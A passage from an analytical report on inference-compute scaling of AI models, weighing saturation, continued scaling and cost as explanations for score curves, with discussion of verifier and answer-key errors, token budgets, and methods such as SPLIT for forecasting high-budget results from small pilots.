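With 64 attempts the ranges are narrow, but they extend only about 16 times past the data and don't account for ordinary sampling error. A cruder method that accounts for this error gives a range from practically zero to 42% for the smaller model on MATH, using 128 problems with 16 attempts each. The proof also assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from feedback.

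### Other causes of a flat or rising curve

Any benchmark score flattens as it nears 100%. A model at 85% that has been gaining 10 points per tenfold increase in compute can keep that pace for only one and a half more such increases. To tell this flattening from a true ceiling, evaluators can use harder tasks, or plot the share of unsolved tasks against compute with both axes logarithmic, where a power law appears as a straight line.

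Wrong answer keys make scores level off just as a true ceiling would. If 2% of the keys are wrong, a model that solves every problem will level off at 98%. FrontierMath's error rate was far higher than that before its correction. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Iyengar found 26 that none of 175 coding systems resolved. Those issues may be too hard, or their tests may reject correct fixes, and someone has to read them to find out which.

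A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take a person longer also take an agent more tokens. If half the tasks in a benchmark needed 1 million tokens and half needed 30 million, the score would stay at 50% between those two budgets, then rise to 100%. AISI says that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week's work can take billions, so even a cap of 100 million would hide much of what a model could do on week-long tasks. Limits on turns or running time have the same effect, so raising the token budget may not improve the score if each run stops after 250 turns.

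The information an agent receives can determine whether a longer budget raises or lowers its score. In one task from *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents estimated the redshifts of galaxies, which indicate their distance. The score was R², where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. With no extra information, a longer budget lowered the mean score from −0.43 to −0.71, probably because agents pursued a wrong approach further. When agents knew the required interface, a longer budget raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. With the full protocol, the score was 0.75 at every budget.

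A curve may also rise because the model changed between compute budgets. This could have happened in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, where the company switched to a better-trained version partway through.

Reporting coverage (the share of questions with at least one correct attempt) as if it were the accuracy of returned answers can make a useless increase look like progress. In *Scaling over Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answer GPQA questions. Going from 4 attempts to 32 raised coverage from 71.7% to 96.5%, but majority voting scored 39.4% at both budgets. Guessing at random among the four options would have given coverage of 68% with 4 attempts and over 99.9% with 32, so the rise is almost no evidence of the model's knowledge of science.

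### What each position predicts

The three positions make different predictions if researchers change one part of a system at a time.

| Experiment | Saturation | Continued scaling | Cost as the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run one model over several orders of magnitude of compute | Accuracy of returned answers goes flat below 100% | Accuracy keeps rising well past the usual budgets, at least with feedback | Accuracy keeps rising, but each new solution eventually costs more than it is worth |
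| Replace the verifier with a perfect one | Accuracy jumps, then stalls on problems the model can't solve | Little change where agents could already test their work | Accuracy rises, but further gains still multiply the budget |
| Make the candidates more diverse | Small gain, because different sources share mistakes | The plateau moves to a higher score or a larger budget | The same score takes less compute |
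| Remove feedback | Little change, because flawed feedback had added little | The plateau comes much sooner | Each solution costs more |
| Run a new model on the old budget range | A higher score, but flat from about the same budget | Still rising where the old model was flat | Old scores become cheap, but new records need the largest budgets |

Replacing the verifier is often the easiest of these experiments. If researchers have an answer key, they can score their existing candidates and compare coverage with the accuracy of the returned answers. If coverage is still rising while accuracy is flat, selection is the bottleneck. If both are flat, a better verifier won't help much, and the next thing to change is the model or how it produces candidates.

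Making candidates more diverse has to improve results more than spending the same compute on the original source. Iyengar calculates that mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B would add 5 points on MATH if the models failed independently. The measured gain was 1.6 points, which is consistent with saturation, though these are old models.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared methods with and without feedback at equal token budgets, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, best-of-N solved 80.0% and a single agent working in a loop with feedback solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, best-of-N solved 77.8% and the agent solved 93.3%. With 20,000 tokens, every method that used feedback solved at least 97.8%. A researcher who tested only best-of-N could have mistaken the method's plateau for a limit of the model. The test is small enough that each task is worth 6.7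 points, and its scores are too close to 100% to show what happens at larger budgets.

In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, feedback helped much more on Humanity's Last Exam than on FrontierMath, so the Humanity's Last Exam results support the prediction of continued scaling much better.

Researchers comparing old and new models should give both the same tasks, tools and budgets. They should also record whether the new model solves tasks the old one did not or solves the same tasks more reliably, because both raise the average. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach only if a model solves it in at least two of five runs, which excludes single lucky successes.

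Scores alone can't test the view that cost limits scaling, because that view predicts much the same curve as continued scaling. Researchers also need the cost of all runs, including failures, and an estimate of what a solution is worth.

### Forecasting from a small budget

If cheap runs could predict expensive ones, nobody would need to pay for the whole curve. In May 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed the formula

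F(N) = F_max·[1 − (1 − p)^N],

where F(N) is performance after N attempts or rounds of revision, p is the chance that each one succeeds, and F_max is the ceiling. The next attempt adds F_max·p·(1 − p)^N. The saturation point is the N at which this gain falls below a chosen threshold ε:

N* = ln[ε / (F_max·p)] / ln(1 − p).

With a 90% ceiling, a 20% success rate and a threshold of one point, the formula puts the saturation point at 13 attempts. With a 1% success rate, even the first attempt adds only 0.9 points, so the saturation point comes immediately, although 100 attempts would raise performance to 57%. The saturation point marks where gains become small, and it isn't evidence of a ceiling because the formula assumes one. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating F_max by running the model with a very large N, but a forecast is supposed to make such runs unnecessary.

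They tested the formula on MATH-500 with models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. For parallel attempts, predicted and observed saturation points had correlations of 0.74 and 0.80. But the predictions and observations came from the same 32 attempts at each problem, so the test shows that the formula describes those attempts fairly well, not that it can forecast results at larger budgets. For revision, the paper estimates p as the round of the first success divided by 32. This is backwards, because it gives a p of 3% to a problem solved in round 1 and 100% to one solved in round 32.

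Kazdan and colleagues ran a harder test. They used small samples to forecast coverage at up to 1,000 attempts, then checked the forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per problem. The usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of coverage, sometimes predicted coverage above 100%. The researchers instead fitted a Beta distribution of success rates directly to the success counts, and gave each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. This was the most accurate of the methods they compared on mathematics, programming and attempts to break safety rules.

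It still depends on the Beta distribution being roughly right. When Singh and Singh fitted a Beta distribution to 64 attempts per problem on GSM8K, it predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, compared with about 0.2% in the data. The model solved 126 of the 127 problems more than 20% of the time and the last one about once in 770 attempts, and a smooth distribution doesn't account for one isolated hard problem. On the other three sets in the table above, the fitted distribution overestimated the unsolved share by 6% to 43%.

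These methods predict coverage, whereas Iyengar's model, SPLIT, published in October 2026, predicts how often the system returns a right answer. It uses a small labelled pilot to estimate how difficult the problems are, how often the verifier errs, and how strongly mistakes are correlated between models and between repeated checks of one answer. The table compares its average error with that of a power law fitted to the same pilot.

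| What the model forecasts | Furthest forecast | SPLIT error (points) | Power-law error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned answers, simulated verifier | 8,192 attempts | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Coverage on the same problems | 8,192 attempts | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Programming contests, real tests | 8,192 attempts | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| HumanEval, real tests | about 128 attempts | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Software agents, answers above a score threshold | 16 runs | 2.7 | 6.7 |
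| Software agents, highest-scoring answer | 16 runs | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Coverage by a pool of 175 software systems | up to 167 systems | 2.2 | 1.9 |

SPLIT has the clearest advantage over a power law where a verifier's false positives flatten the curve, because the power law keeps predicting growth. Its long-range predictions gain the most with a simulated verifier, whose errors match the model's assumptions. With real tests the advantage is only about half a point, and the power law does better on coverage and on picking the highest-scoring answer.

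Accounting for correlation also improved forecasts of the gains from changing a system. SPLIT predicted that mixing Llama and Gemma would add 2.4 points. The real gain was 1.6, while assuming independence implies a gain of 5. SPLIT also predicted that using nine judge calls instead of one on 64 GPQA candidates would add 4.6 points, and the real gain was 4.8. A version that assumed the judges had the same error rates on every question predicted 10.0.

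Forecasts from old models don't carry over to new ones. When the pilot contained only the oldest of the 175 software systems, every method badly underestimated what the later systems would solve. A good forecast of one model's plateau is therefore compatible with the claim that newer models solve more before they plateau.

Long agent runs are harder to forecast than smooth loss curves. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had language models read the first 20% of a training run and predict the rest. On smooth loss curves, the best model had about a third of the error of repeating the last value. On the progress of a single AI research agent, the same approach was no better than repeating the last value. It worked better when the forecaster read several runs of a task together, and could then rank tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with a rank correlation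 of 0.72. An evaluator could use such a ranking to decide which tasks deserve larger budgets, even without knowing where performance on any of them will level off.

AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. It is also developing ways to forecast the results of high-compute runs from runs that use less, though it lists whether this can work as an open question. The check can fail when a model needs a lot of compute before it completes a task at all. On the hacking test The Last Ones, completions began only at 30 million tokens or more, so an evaluator who compared 10 million with 20 million might have stopped too soon. Counting the steps completed would reduce that risk.

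### Results that would count against each position

The saturation position would be hard to defend if a fixed model with an ordinary, fallible verifier kept returning more right answers as inference compute grew by another three or four orders of magnitude, on tasks with sound answer keys. If the position is right, false positives and repeated mistakes should stop the gains before then. Rising coverage wouldn't count against saturation, since its proponents already accept it, and neither would success with a proof checker.

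The continued-scaling position is easiest to test on failures. A developer could take 30 random problems that its agents failed to solve and give each ten times the budget. If the agents solved none, their true success rate on such problems at that budget would probably be below 10%. That result alone wouldn't establish a ceiling, because the agents might need a hundred times the original budget. The evidence for a ceiling would be much stronger if several generations of models levelled off at the same score and the same budget, on tasks with reliable feedback and plenty of room for improvement. A flat curve from one old model wouldn't be enough, because it is already expected under the continued-scaling position.

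The cost position would be wrong about a field if the full cost of a solution, including failed runs, stayed a small, steady fraction of human cost as tasks grew from hours to weeks. It would also be wrong if performance leveled off while compute was still cheap. HealthBench scores leveled off within 16,000 tokens, which cost at most 64 cents at Anthropic's price, so cost wasn't the limit there. The best evidence for the position would be scores that were still rising when users stopped paying for more compute, with records showing that they stopped because the next gain cost more than it was worth to them.
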